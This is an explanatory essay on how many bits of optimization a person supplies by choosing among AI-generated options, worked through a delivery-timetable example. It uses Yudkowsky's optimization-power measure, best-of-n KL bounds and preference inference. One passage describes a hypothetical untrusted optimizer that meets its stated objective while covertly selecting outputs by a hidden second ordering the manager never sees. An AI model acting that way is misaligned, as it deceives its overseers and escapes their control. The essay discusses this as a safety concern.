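# How many bits of optimization a person supplies by choosing among AI-generated options

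## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many AI tools propose options and leave a person to choose, as when an image generator returns four pictures or a planning program returns several schedules and the user keeps one. How much of the result comes from the user's choice and how much from the machine's search matters for authorship and control. Some writers measure the user's contribution in bits, a unit from information theory. Under the most obvious way of counting, the user supplies a few bits and the machine supplies many times more.

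For example, an AI system might search through possible timetables for a firm's delivery vans and show the manager eight. Each is so good that only one random timetable in 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, would do as well. The manager picks one. The claim under test is that the manager supplied at most 3 bits of optimization and the AI system about 40.

The 3 is log2 8, since 2^3 = 8, and the 40 comes from the one in 2^40 in the same way. If the system shows k timetables instead of eight, the manager's figure becomes at most log2 k, which grows very slowly as k increases. A menu of 1,024 timetables would give the manager at most 10 bits, and reaching 40 by choosing alone would require a menu of about 1.1 trillion. The claim therefore looks robust, because no menu that a person could read would bring the manager's figure close to 40.

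### Bits, orderings and distributions

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon's theory of communication uses this unit to measure entropy, which is how unpredictable a source is. The formula for entropy contains a logarithm, which people usually take to base 2 to get a result in bits, according to *Forecasting progress in language models*.

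Each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose a colleague wants to find out which of the eight timetables the manager picked and may ask only yes-or-no questions. "Is it one of the first four?" leaves four candidates, a second question leaves two, and a third leaves one. Forty such answers would single out one timetable among about 1.1 trillion. The colleague learns less if the pick was predictable, which is one reason to say that the pick carries "at most" 3 bits. If the manager takes the first timetable on the list nine times in ten, and the others equally often the rest of the time, the pick carries only about 0.75 bits on average.

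A choice can supply information without optimizing anything. If the manager chose by rolling an eight-sided die, the colleague would still have 3 bits to discover, but nobody would say that the die had improved the deliveries. Optimization also needs a direction. A preference ordering provides one by ranking outcomes from worse to better, without specifying how much better. For example, the manager can rank timetable A above B and B above C without specifying whether A saves an hour or half a minute over B.

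Measuring optimization also requires a reference distribution, which gives the probability assumed for each outcome if no optimization takes place. In the example, every possible timetable is equally likely under this distribution. The proposal distribution gives the probability that the AI system proposes each option. It is very different from the reference distribution because the system hardly ever proposes a typical random timetable.

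The claim's 40 search bits measure how rarely the reference distribution would yield options like those the AI system's search finds, before anyone chooses among them. The 3 selection bits measure what the manager's choice adds to the proposal distribution, so they exclude any quality that all eight proposals already shared. Suppose that one in eight of the system's proposals gives every driver Sunday off. A manager who cares about Sundays can make that result more likely by choosing, but choosing among eight proposals can't make any kind of timetable more than eight times as likely as it would be with a single proposal. That factor of eight gives the cap of 3 bits, which can be proved in a few lines.

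### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The AI system's 40 bits rest on a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and its risks. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks for a preference ordering and a measure over the possible outcomes, meaning a way to say how much of the whole space any group of outcomes takes up. With finitely many outcomes one can simply count them. Take the outcome that the process reached, count every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the total. The resulting fraction is the size of the target that the process hit. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. If P stands for probability under the reference distribution, then for an outcome x

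$$\text{optimization power}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

The measure uses a logarithm because the fractions become unmanageably small. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several definitions of this kind, gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the achievement counts as 2 bits. The best outcome would count as 3 bits and the fourth best as 1. The worst counts as 0, because all eight outcomes are at least as good as it is. Moving from last place to fourth therefore adds 1 bit, the same as moving from second to first, regardless of how much the person values either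 improvement.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely by default. The 2023 post instead uses a default probability distribution, which represents what one expects either if nobody acts or after some default action. If the two best of the eight outcomes would together occur half the time by default, reaching the second best counts as 1 bit of optimization, rather than the 2 bits that counting outcomes gives.

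Its writers also tried to make the measure reflect how much better one outcome is than another. With three outcomes, they suggest, reaching the second best should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. One version they considered measured each outcome's value from the worst outcome upwards. It failed because adding a catastrophe to the list, even one with no chance of happening, can bring the number of bits as close to zero as one likes. They had no satisfactory replacement to offer, and the timetable figures likewise use only a ranking.

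In Yudkowsky's smallest example, a single switch will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the good setting takes one bit. He uses the example to make a point about entropy, but it also shows that a few bits can matter a great deal. The manager's contribution could therefore be important even though it is only 3 bits.

The measure also does not count effort. A program that tested a trillion timetables one after another and a program that went almost directly to a good one get the same 40 bits if they end at equally good timetables. One reader of the 2008 post objected that the metric leaves out the number of trials, and another thought that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill. Yudkowsky answered the second that he was not trying to describe how hard a space is to search by one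 particular method. That seems a fair reply, but it means that "the AI system supplied 40 bits" describes how rare the result is, although readers could easily take it to describe an amount of work.

Yudkowsky concedes that optimization power can't be calculated exactly for the vast majority of real problems, and he offers his definition as a standard to aim at. Nobody could rank every possible timetable for a real fleet. The 40 in the example is assumed for illustration, whereas the 3 follows from the number of options on the menu.

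### Who reasons in this way

The full comparison, log2 k bits from the person against a much larger number from the machine, does not seem to have a standard source, though its parts appear separately. Yudkowsky's post gives a way to count the machine's bits, but it is about optimizers in general, and its examples do not include a person choosing from a machine's list.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the cap as a lemma in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They train language models with rewards decided by coin toss, to see how far a model can improve when the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. They repeat the training several times and often report the best run. Picking that run by its accuracy brings in some information about the correct answers. By their lemma, the pick can convey at most log2 N bits for N fixed candidates, so at most three bits for eight.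 They do not present this as a bound on how much better the chosen run is. Their candidates are training runs and no manager is involved, but the arithmetic is the same.

The essayist Gwern's use of the image generator Midjourney to make illustrations is closer to the timetable case. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (Gwern, 2025) asks how many bits the process extracts from the user. Gwern counts each choice among four samples as less than 2 bits, and puts the total for one finished picture, including everything else he fed into it, at under 65 bits. His purpose is nearly the opposite of the claim's, since he thinks careless AI images are poor because their makers put in so few bits, and he wants people to put in more. He compares his total with that of a typical blog illustration, but not with any figure for the generator's own search.

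*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines the human contribution as the information in the person's input relative to the total information in the finished output. Dividing the timetable figures in the same way would give the manager a share of 3 out of 43, or 7 percent, but the total information in an output is not its optimization power. A page of random letters contains a great deal of information, because it takes many bits to write down exactly, yet it has not been optimized. The 2024 ratio is therefore a precedent for dividing the credit, but it provides little support for these particular numbers.

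The argument has three steps. Chance would produce options this good once in 2^40 tries, so the search supplied 40 bits. The manager then answered one question with eight possible answers, which comes to at most 3 bits. The machine therefore did nearly all of the steering. Given the definitions, the first two steps seem sound, but the third also assumes that the two figures are amounts of the same thing.

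### What the claim leaves open

By the ordering that produced the 40 bits, the eight timetables are about equally good, so a manager who shared that ordering exactly would add almost nothing by picking one. If the choice was worth making, the manager was probably ranking the timetables by something that the system's score left out, such as which drivers get home for dinner. The 3 bits and the 40 then refer to different orderings, and it is unclear which ordering the total should use. Yudkowsky raises a general form of this difficulty by asking how an observer who sees a random-looking pattern of thirty coin tosses can know that no mind wanted exactly that pattern. He answers that the observer must infer the preferences from part of the evidence and then check that they predict the rest. A single pick from eight timetables gives an observer very little evidence of what the manager wanted.

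The comparison with random timetables is just as open to challenge, because no delivery firm draws its timetable at random. If an experienced planner's drafts reached the same standard about once in a thousand attempts, the search would supply 10 bits measured against those drafts, instead of 40, for the same eight timetables. Yudkowsky himself remarks that a solution that looks obvious to a human observer will not seem improbable to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it.

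The count of eight options also needs checking. The system may have returned two timetables in four versions each, with the versions differing only in which of two identical vans goes out first. The manager then has only two meaningfully different options, so choosing between them supplies at most 1 bit.

The manager may have done more than choose. Somebody told the system how many vans there are, which customers cannot wait and what makes one timetable better than another. Kreminski (2025) shows how much such instructions can matter by comparing four images made from the bare prompt "cat pirate" with three made from more exact descriptions. The first four reflect almost nothing except what the generator had already learned. Log2 8 measures only the choice from the menu, so it leaves out any instructions the manager gave beforehand.

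People also change the options they are shown. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe a writing tool they built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, that shows many possible continuations of a story as branches of a tree. They found that some interface designs let a writer grow coherent passages "through curation alone", which is the situation the claim assumes. But they considered this a passive way to work, and began adding features that let writers edit the text, merge the good parts of two branches and keep notes outside the tree. A manager who moves two stops from the third timetable into the fifth is also merging options. The timetable the vans then follow was not one of the original eight, so the cap on choosing one of eight does not apply to it.

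## Why choosing one of k options adds at most log2 k bits

At least three arguments lead to the cap of log2 k bits. The first limits how much an observer can learn from a pick, and the second limits how much more likely a pick can make any given kind of result. The third calculates the effect of always picking the best option by a fixed ranking. For a manager choosing among eight timetables, each argument gives a limit of 3 bits. However, the arguments measure different things, so a manager can supply the full 3 bits by one measure and none by another.

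### What a pick tells an observer

Suppose the manager picks option i with probability p_i. The entropy of the pick is the average of log2(1/p_i), with each option weighted by its own probability. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Therefore

$$\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}\;\le\;\log_2\sum_i p_i\cdot\frac{1}{p_i}\;=\;\log_2 k,$$

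and the two sides are equal only when the manager is equally likely to pick each of the k options.

This limits what a colleague can learn about the manager's tastes from one pick, since the pick can't reveal more information than it contains. Mao and colleagues' lemma limits information in this sense. We can infer very little from it about the quality of the result, as the eight-sided die example showed. If a colleague has seen the menu and knows the manager's tastes perfectly, the colleague learns nothing from the pick, yet the manager still gets a better timetable than a random pick would have given.

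### How much a pick can raise a probability

A limit on improvement has to compare the chosen option with what the AI system would have supplied without any choosing. Call the options X_1 to X_k and the chosen one Y. Let A be any set of timetables, such as those that give every driver Sunday off, and let q(A) be the probability that an option falls in A, averaged over the k places on the menu. Then

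$$P(Y\in A)\;\le\;P(\text{at least one } X_i\in A)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(X_i\in A)\;=\;k\,q(A).$$

The first inequality holds because the manager can pick a Sunday-off timetable only if the menu contains one. The second holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

The proof assumes nothing about how the manager chooses. The manager could study every route for a week, or consult someone who knows next month's traffic, and the factor of k would still apply. It doesn't assume that the system produced the options independently either, although this affects how close the manager can get to the limit. Suppose again that one proposal in eight gives every driver Sunday off:

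- If the eight proposals are independent, a menu contains at least one such timetable about 66 percent of the time. A manager who always takes it makes Sunday off 5.25 times as likely as it would be with a single proposal, which is 2.4 bits.
- If the system deliberately varies its menu so that exactly one of the eight timetables gives Sunday off, the manager can always have it. The probability rises by the full factor of eight, or 3 bits.
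- If the system shows eight copies of one timetable, the probability stays at one in eight and choosing adds nothing.

When the proposals are independent, the manager gets closer to the limit if the wanted feature is rarer. If only one proposal in a thousand has the feature, choosing from eight raises the chance of getting it to 7.97 in a thousand, just below the limit of 8 in a thousand, because the eight rarely include more than one proposal with the feature.

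The same arithmetic applies to shortlists. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* describes parents who have 16 children on average, of whom all but 2 must die or fail to reproduce for the population to stay stable. This counts as 3 bits of selection pressure, since 16 is eight times 2. A manager who cut 16 timetables down to 2 and then tossed a coin could make any kind of timetable at most eight times as likely.

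The same inequality also limits a more general measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let p(x) be the probability that the manager ends up with timetable x, and q(x) the probability that the system proposes it in an average place on the menu. For each timetable, take the logarithm of p(x)/q(x), and then average the results using the manager's probabilities:

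$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\le\;\log_2 k.$$

The set A can contain just one timetable x, so p(x)/q(x) is at most k. Every logarithm in the sum is therefore at most log2 k, and so is their average.

### The best of k by a fixed ranking

A chooser usually shifts the distribution by less than the cap. Machine learning researchers have worked out the exact shift for best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs from a language model and keeps the one a scorer ranks highest. The same calculation applies to the manager if the proposals are independent and the manager always picks the best of k by a fixed ranking without ties.

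Let u be the share of the system's proposals that rank below a given timetable, so that a timetable with u = 0.9 beats nine proposals in ten. If the system can produce a vast number of timetables, each of them very unlikely, then a single proposal is equally likely to have any value of u between 0 and 1. The best of k proposals has a value below u only if all k do, which happens with probability u^k. The corresponding density is k u^(k-1), compared with a density of 1 for a single proposal. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

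$$\int_0^1 ku^{k-1}\ln\!\left(ku^{k-1}\right)du=\ln k+(k-1)\int_0^1 ku^{k-1}\ln u\,du=\ln k-\frac{k-1}{k},$$

because the remaining integral equals -1/k. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches the formula through the same integral.

Natural logarithms give an answer in nats, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. In bits the formula becomes log2 k - 1.44(k-1)/k. For eight timetables it gives 3 - 1.26 = 1.74 bits, a little over half the 3-bit cap.

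On any one menu, a manager who is certain to take the best of the eight timetables makes it eight times as likely to be chosen as a random pick would, which is worth the full 3 bits. The KL divergence is 1.26 bits smaller because it compares only finished timetables, across all the menus the system might show, and leaves out the seven rejected on each menu. The best timetable on one menu could have been an ordinary proposal on another. The missing 1.26 bits measure how surprising it would be, on average, for seven fresh proposals all to rank below the pick.

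### When the formula is exact

For several years researchers took ln n - (n-1)/n to be the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from a language model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists six papers that do so. It proves that when the model has finitely many possible outputs and no two get the same score, the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value.

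In their simplest counterexample, someone tosses a fair coin n times and keeps heads if it comes up at all. With eight tosses, the chance of heads rises from one half to 255/256. The KL divergence is 0.96 bits, but the formula gives 1.74. With a thousand tosses, the formula gives 8.52 bits, but the true divergence can't exceed 1 bit because the probability of heads starts at one half and can at most double.

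The error is negligible if the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n-1)δ nats. For a menu of eight, with no timetable more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0002 bits. But the overshoot grows without limit as n rises far above 1/p, where p is the probability of the best output. They also tested the formula on Gemma 9B, a language model from Google. For prompts that allow little variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 samples.

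Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously, so that no single score has any probability of its own. Language models don't meet this condition because their outputs are discrete, each with its own probability, but a planning program with an enormous number of possible timetables can come very close. Mroueh also extends the upper bound to scorers that give some outputs equal scores, provided that the selection leaves the relative frequencies of those outputs unchanged, as breaking ties at random does. The proof uses the data processing inequality, the general fact that passing two distributions through the same process, such as one that lumps several outcomes together, can't make them easier to tell apart.

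The cap and the formula are both limits of a bound that Mroueh derives for the Rényi divergences. These divergences have an adjustable setting, α, and a higher α gives more weight to the outcomes whose probability has risen most. The bound approaches ln n - (n-1)/n as α approaches 1, and ln n as α grows without limit. Roughly, the cap describes the largest increase in probability that choosing can produce, and the KL divergence describes a typical one.

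A person choosing among independent proposals can reach the cap by not fixing their number in advance. Many users request new proposals until they see one that is good enough, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the proposals is good enough, the user sees 1/w proposals on average, and the KL divergence is exactly log2(1/w) bits. A manager who requests timetables until one is in the top eighth therefore sees eight on average and moves the distribution by 3 bits, compared with 1.74 bits for taking the best of a fixed eight. The limit still holds, with the average number of proposals in place of k.

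### The pick on Yudkowsky's scale

The KL divergence measures how far a manager's choices move the distribution, but not whether they move it toward better or worse options. Always taking the worst of eight timetables gives the same 1.74 bits as always taking the best. The measure from *Measuring Optimization Power* does depend on direction. To score the manager's pick alone, we replace the reference distribution with the proposal distribution. The score is then log2(1/p), where p is the probability that a fresh proposal would be at least as good as the pick.

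Even with no choosing, a single proposal scores exactly 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, on average. Half of single proposals score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2, an eighth at least 3, and so on. In nats, the scores follow an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that if a score is known to exceed some value, it exceeds that value by 1 nat on average.

That property gives the average score for the best of k. Line up the k scores from lowest to highest. The lowest of k such scores averages 1/k nats. Above that level the other k-1 scores effectively start afresh, so the next one up is on average 1/(k-1) higher, and the pattern continues until the highest score, which is on average 1 nat above the one below it. Adding the steps gives

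$$H_k=1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1k \text{ nats},$$

which mathematicians call the kth harmonic number.

For eight timetables, H_8 is 2.72 nats, or 3.92 bits. This is more than the 3-bit cap on what choosing can add because it includes 1.44 bits that would have been there if the manager had accepted a single proposal unseen. Choosing adds the remaining H_k - 1 nats, which for eight timetables is 2.48 bits. The amount added by choosing is always below ln k, since each of the terms 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/k is smaller than the matching slice of area under the curve 1/x between 1 and k.

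In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader suggests a relative measure, which is the average score of the new outcomes minus the average they would get if scored against their own distribution. For a ranking without ties and a vast number of possible outcomes, the subtracted average is always 1 nat, which again leaves H_k - 1.

The average gain is also at most log2 k when the options are correlated or the manager follows some other rule. Choosing can make any group of timetables at most k times as likely, so the best possible result is to land in the top 1/k of proposals every time. Timetables there score log2 k bits for being in that group, plus an average of 1.44 bits for their position within it. A single unselected proposal also averages 1.44 bits, so the largest possible average gain is exactly log2 k.

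The table compares the log2 k cap with the two figures for a chooser who always takes the best of k independent proposals according to a fixed ranking without ties. All figures are in bits.

| Options shown (k) | Cap (log2 k) | KL divergence | Average gain in score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 1.74 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 6.04 |
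| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 9.36 |

For long menus, the KL divergence stays about 1.44 bits below the cap and the gain about 0.61 bits below it. The cap is therefore a good approximation for a program that picks from a thousand samples, but rather loose for a person who picks from two or four. With two options, the KL divergence is little more than a quarter of the 1-bit cap. These figures don't measure how much each bit is worth to the chooser.

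### Lucky and careless picks

The cap limits an average over many menus, and a single pick can score far above it. Suppose one of the eight timetables is so good that only one proposal in a thousand would match it. If the manager picks it, that pick scores 9.97 bits. Only about 0.8 percent of menus contain a timetable that good, but scores above 3 bits are common. They only require a timetable in the top eighth of proposals, and about two menus in three contain one. Even after subtracting the 1.44 bits that an unselected proposal averages, about three picks in ten score above 3 bits. One excellent result is therefore not enough to conclude that the person who chose it did more than choose.

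Careless managers supply fewer bits than the table shows. A manager who reads only the first three timetables and takes the best gains 1.2 bits on average if the system lists its proposals in random order, and would gain no more from a menu of eighty. A manager who finds the best of the eight half the time and otherwise picks at random gains 1.24 bits on average, half the 2.48 bits gained by always choosing the best. Always taking the worst of the eight lowers the average score by 1.26 bits compared with accepting a single proposal unseen. The length of the menu therefore gives only an upper limit on the manager's average contribution.

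All of these figures are also measured relative to the system's proposals. Suppose that half of all random timetables would give every driver Sunday off, but that the system packs the week so tightly that only one in a thousand of its proposals does. A manager who wants free Sundays can raise the chance to almost eight in a thousand by choosing well among eight proposals. That is nearly the full 3 bits relative to the proposal distribution, yet a random timetable would still be about 60 times as likely to give every driver Sunday off. With a different baseline, a small amount of information can also allow much more optimization than the cap suggests. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) describes a case in which one observed bit makes arbitrarily many bits of optimization possible.

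## Whose preference ordering the count uses

The number of bits of optimization depends on a preference ordering as well as a baseline. *Optimization*, a reference page Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, assigns 19.9 bits to a one-in-a-million solution, but only relative to the preferences of whoever is counting. Someone with different preferences would assign the same solution a different number.

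If the AI system searched for the shortest total driving time, a timetable on the manager's menu might have a driving time that only one random timetable in 2^40 can match or beat. That timetable scores 40 bits by driving time. A colleague who sells advertising space on the vans might want them on the road for as long as possible. By that ordering, nearly every random timetable is at least as good, so the same timetable scores about a trillionth of a bit. Someone else may care only whether the depot can close by six, which half of all random timetables allow. If this timetable allows it too, it scores 1 bit.

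The number of bits the manager supplies varies in the same way, even though the cap of log2 k holds for any ordering that someone fixes before the menu appears. A manager who always picks the timetable with the least driving time from eight independent ones gains an average of 2.48 bits when the timetables are ranked by driving time, loses an average of 1.26 bits when they are ranked by the advertiser's ordering, and gains nothing on average when the ordering is unrelated to driving time.

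A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar problem about the switch that saves the world. Setting the switch also releases a photon of waste heat, and the reader asked whether another mind would see only a "photon maximiser" that had hit the switch by accident. The formula works with either preference ordering, so something outside the formula has to determine which one to use.

### Four candidate orderings

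The AI system's own score is the easiest ordering to use, because somebody wrote it down before the search began. It is also the right one for judging the search. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* warns against calling a machine that makes huge numbers of paperclips unintelligent because it makes few staples. Similarly, a program that minimizes driving time hasn't searched badly just because the drivers dislike the results.

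The manager's preferences at the moment of choice can cover things the score omits, but they may also include some that the manager would later disown. For example, a manager might pick a timetable because it avoids an awkward call to one customer, then regret it a few days later.

The manager's considered preferences are those that would survive more thought, or a month of running the timetable. They can differ from the preferences behind the pick for many reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention loss aversion, inconsistency over time, forgetfulness and false beliefs in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Considered preferences probably matter most to the firm, but they are hard to find out, and even the manager may not know them.

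An observer can also try to infer an ordering from what the manager picks. This requires no access to the manager's thoughts, but it can easily become circular.

For questions about control, one of the manager's own orderings seems the natural choice, since control over a result means being able to get what one wants. The claim's 40 bits are counted using the AI system's score, so they apply to the manager's ordering only to the extent that the two orderings agree.

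### When the orderings agree, are unrelated or conflict

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the eight timetables are independent random draws from the one in 2^40 timetables that meet the system's standard for driving time.

If the manager also wants the shortest driving time, both figures belong on the same scale. A single proposal averages 41.44 bits, with 40 for reaching the standard and 1.44 for how far above the standard it ranks. The best of the eight averages 43.92 bits, so the manager adds 2.48 bits by choosing it. However, the system already has the scores and could have made the same choice itself.

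Now suppose that the manager cares only about who gets home for dinner, which is unrelated to driving time. By the manager's ordering, the eight timetables are no better than eight random ones, so the search contributes nothing. A single timetable averages 1.44 bits and the best of the eight averages 3.92, so the manager's pick supplies the entire gain of 2.48 bits. By driving time, the search still contributes 40 bits and the pick adds nothing on average.

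The orderings could also be exact opposites, as they are for the colleague who sells advertising. The system's best timetables are then the colleague's worst, and each scores almost 0 bits. Yudkowsky's measure can't go below zero, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly bad timetable from a terrible one. We can measure the damage by counting the random timetables that are at least as bad. By that count, a single proposal is 41.44 bits bad on average, and the least bad of eight is 40.18 bits bad. A colleague who chose from the menu would therefore undo 1.26 bits of the 41.44-bit loss. The same pick would still gain its usual 2.48 bits when measured against the proposal distribution.

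### When the orderings partly agree

A real manager's wishes probably overlap with the score without matching it. Suppose that, across random timetables, the AI system's score and the manager's valuation are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that a timetable's expected position on one curve is a fixed fraction of its position on the other. We measure positions in standard deviations from the average. The manager's view of the system's proposals then follows in four steps:

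1. A share of 2^-40 is about 9.1 × 10^-13. On a bell curve, this share of cases lies more than 7.05 standard deviations above the average, so a timetable that scores 40 bits is 7.05 standard deviations up by the AI system's score.
2. The expected position by the manager's valuation is the correlation times the position by the score, or 0.5 × 7.05 = 3.52 standard deviations.
3. About 0.0213 percent of a bell curve lies more than 3.52 standard deviations above the average, which is one random timetable in 4,700.
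4. Log2 of 4,700 is 12.2, so by the manager's valuation a typical timetable of this kind is worth about 12 bits.

Halving the number of standard deviations removes more than two-thirds of the bits because the probability of exceeding z standard deviations on a bell curve falls roughly as e^(-z²/2), which makes the number of bits grow roughly with z². The number of bits that carries over therefore grows roughly with the square of the correlation. The table applies the same steps to other correlations.

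| Correlation | Standard deviations up by the manager's valuation | Bits by the manager's ordering |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 7.05 | 40.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.34 | 33.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.93 | 21.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 12.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.11 | 5.9 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The last row shows 1 bit because half of all random timetables are at least as good as the middle one. Even a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call close agreement, lowers the count from 40 bits to 33.

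Individual timetables vary around these figures. With a correlation of 0.5, the manager's valuations of timetables with the same score have a standard deviation of 0.87, so about two-thirds of those timetables are worth between 8 and 17 bits to the manager. The manager can exploit this variation when choosing among them.

Assuming bell curves is harmless, because we can relabel any ordering of a vast number of timetables with numbers that follow a bell curve without changing any timetable's rank. The result does depend on the two orderings being related in the same way among extraordinary timetables as among ordinary ones. A search that goes far enough may find timetables that score well because of mistakes in the score, such as credit for a route across a bridge that closed last year. The manager would then receive fewer than 12 bits.

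The calculation also assumes that the proposals are typical of timetables with their score. *How to safely use an optimizer* considers a system that nobody can trust to produce typical outputs, because its output might meet the stated objective and also serve some other purpose. If there are 2^100 possible timetables, 2^60 of them reach the 40-bit standard, and the system could choose among those by a second preference ordering that the manager never sees.

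### Reading the ordering off the choice

An observer who doesn't know what the manager wants might assume it is whatever the manager picked. The chosen timetable then ranks first by definition. It scores the full 3 bits if we count the eight timetables on the menu, and 100 bits if we count all 2^100 possible ones. Any pick would get the same score, even one made by rolling a die, so the score gives no information about the manager.

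Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases, a method called revealed preference. This method causes a problem when we use the same choice both to infer the ordering and to test how well the chooser did by it. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole more often than in a small one. The commenter admitted that treating those frequencies as the ball's preferences, then using them to measure its optimization power, "gets a bit circular".

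The same problem applies to whole patterns of behaviour. *Goals and short descriptions* explains that for any policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act, someone can construct a reward that would produce it through training. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) avoid this circularity by scoring a system against something specified separately, such as a known utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, or a class of candidate functions.

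In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that an inferred preference ordering must justify its own complexity. Suppose that one person sends another a message describing what happened. Stating at the start what some mind wants and how powerful it is helps only if this shortens the rest of the message by more than the length of the statement. The evidence has to cover the mind's existence, preferences and power before any is left over as what Yudkowsky calls "epistemic profit". He adds that there must be no simpler explanation that does as well. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to. Similarly, if a manager always takes the first timetable on the list, that rule describes the picks better than any theory about the manager's preferences.

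Naming the manager's single choice from eight timetables takes 3 bits. An observer could instead state a preference ordering and add that the manager took the best timetable by it. If the observer builds that ordering around the pick, the ordering has to single out one timetable from eight, which already takes 3 bits, so the description is no shorter than naming the timetable directly.

A common preference can take fewer bits to state. If half of all managers want the shortest driving time, an efficient code uses 1 bit for that ordering. A pick that fits it then takes 1 bit to describe instead of 3. A single choice can therefore meet Yudkowsky's test, but only if the ordering was already likely before the choice and the observer learned that from something other than this pick. An ordering that takes 3 bits or more to state cannot shorten the description of one choice from eight.

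Repeated choices are much more informative than a single one. An ordering that takes 20 bits to state and predicts every choice exactly shortens the total description after seven choices, which would otherwise take 21 bits to describe. If it predicts only 80 percent of choices and the errors are spread evenly over the other seven timetables, it saves an average of 1.72 bits per choice, so it takes twelve choices to save more than 20 bits.

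The AI system's output leaves more bits for stating the ordering, because a timetable in the top 2^-40 by some ordering can save about 40 bits. An observer could use 25 bits to state the ordering and still save about 15. Yudkowsky still cautioned a reader that for a single problem, stating the goal may not make the message much shorter than stating the output. With a planning program, though, the observer can usually read the scoring rule in the code.

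*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a similar idea into a calculation. It starts with even odds that a system is an agent or a device. An agent pursues one of several goals and usually, but not always, takes the best action, while a device simply turns inputs into outputs. The prior weights of the possible goals add up to one, so a longer list leaves less weight for each. Bayes' rule then updates the odds based on what the system does. The paper illustrates the method with a triangle that moves around a small grid, where four coloured balloons are its possible goals.

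Their formulas give a neat answer for the manager. Suppose that there are eight equally weighted goals and that each timetable on the menu is best for exactly one of them. On a first choice, an agent has a one-half chance of taking its best option, and the other half is spread over the remaining seven. Whatever the manager picks, the agent description gives that pick a probability of

$$\frac18\cdot\frac12+\frac78\cdot\frac1{14}=\frac18.$$

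The device description also gives 1/8, because nothing is known about how the device responds to a new menu, so the odds stay even. If a second pick from a fresh menu serves the same goal, the probability that the manager is an agent rises to 75 percent, and a third such pick raises it to 94 percent. If the list had contained only one goal, a single matching pick would have raised that probability to 80 percent.

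Neither method shows that the manager really has the inferred preferences. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the approach of Orseau and colleagues to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system pursues goals. On this view, we can only say how well describing the system as pursuing goals fits its behaviour.

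Armstrong and Mindermann make a stronger objection. They show that even perfect predictions of everything a person will do don't determine what the person wants. A manager who always picks the shortest timetable might want short driving times and choose well, or might want long ones and choose as badly as possible. Both accounts predict the same picks, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that both take about equally long to state in any reasonable programming language, so a preference for simple explanations can't decide between them. Yet measured against the proposal distribution, picking the shortest of eight timetables averages 3.92 bits on the first account and 0.18 on the second.

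This matters less for Yudkowsky, who wants to predict where a process will steer, because both accounts predict short driving times. But it matters a great deal for judging whether the manager got what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions that behaviour can't supply. The natural assumption here is that people who choose a timetable are usually trying to get a good one, which seems safe for a delivery firm.

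### Incomplete and newly formed preferences

So far the manager has been able to rank any two timetables. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) notes that social scientists often describe goals by such an ordering, and warns that simple descriptions can leave out a person's competing goals. A manager with competing goals can still have a complete ordering, for example by always putting safety first and using driving time only to break ties. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) considers harder cases, where someone must pursue several objectives at once and can't reduce them to one another.

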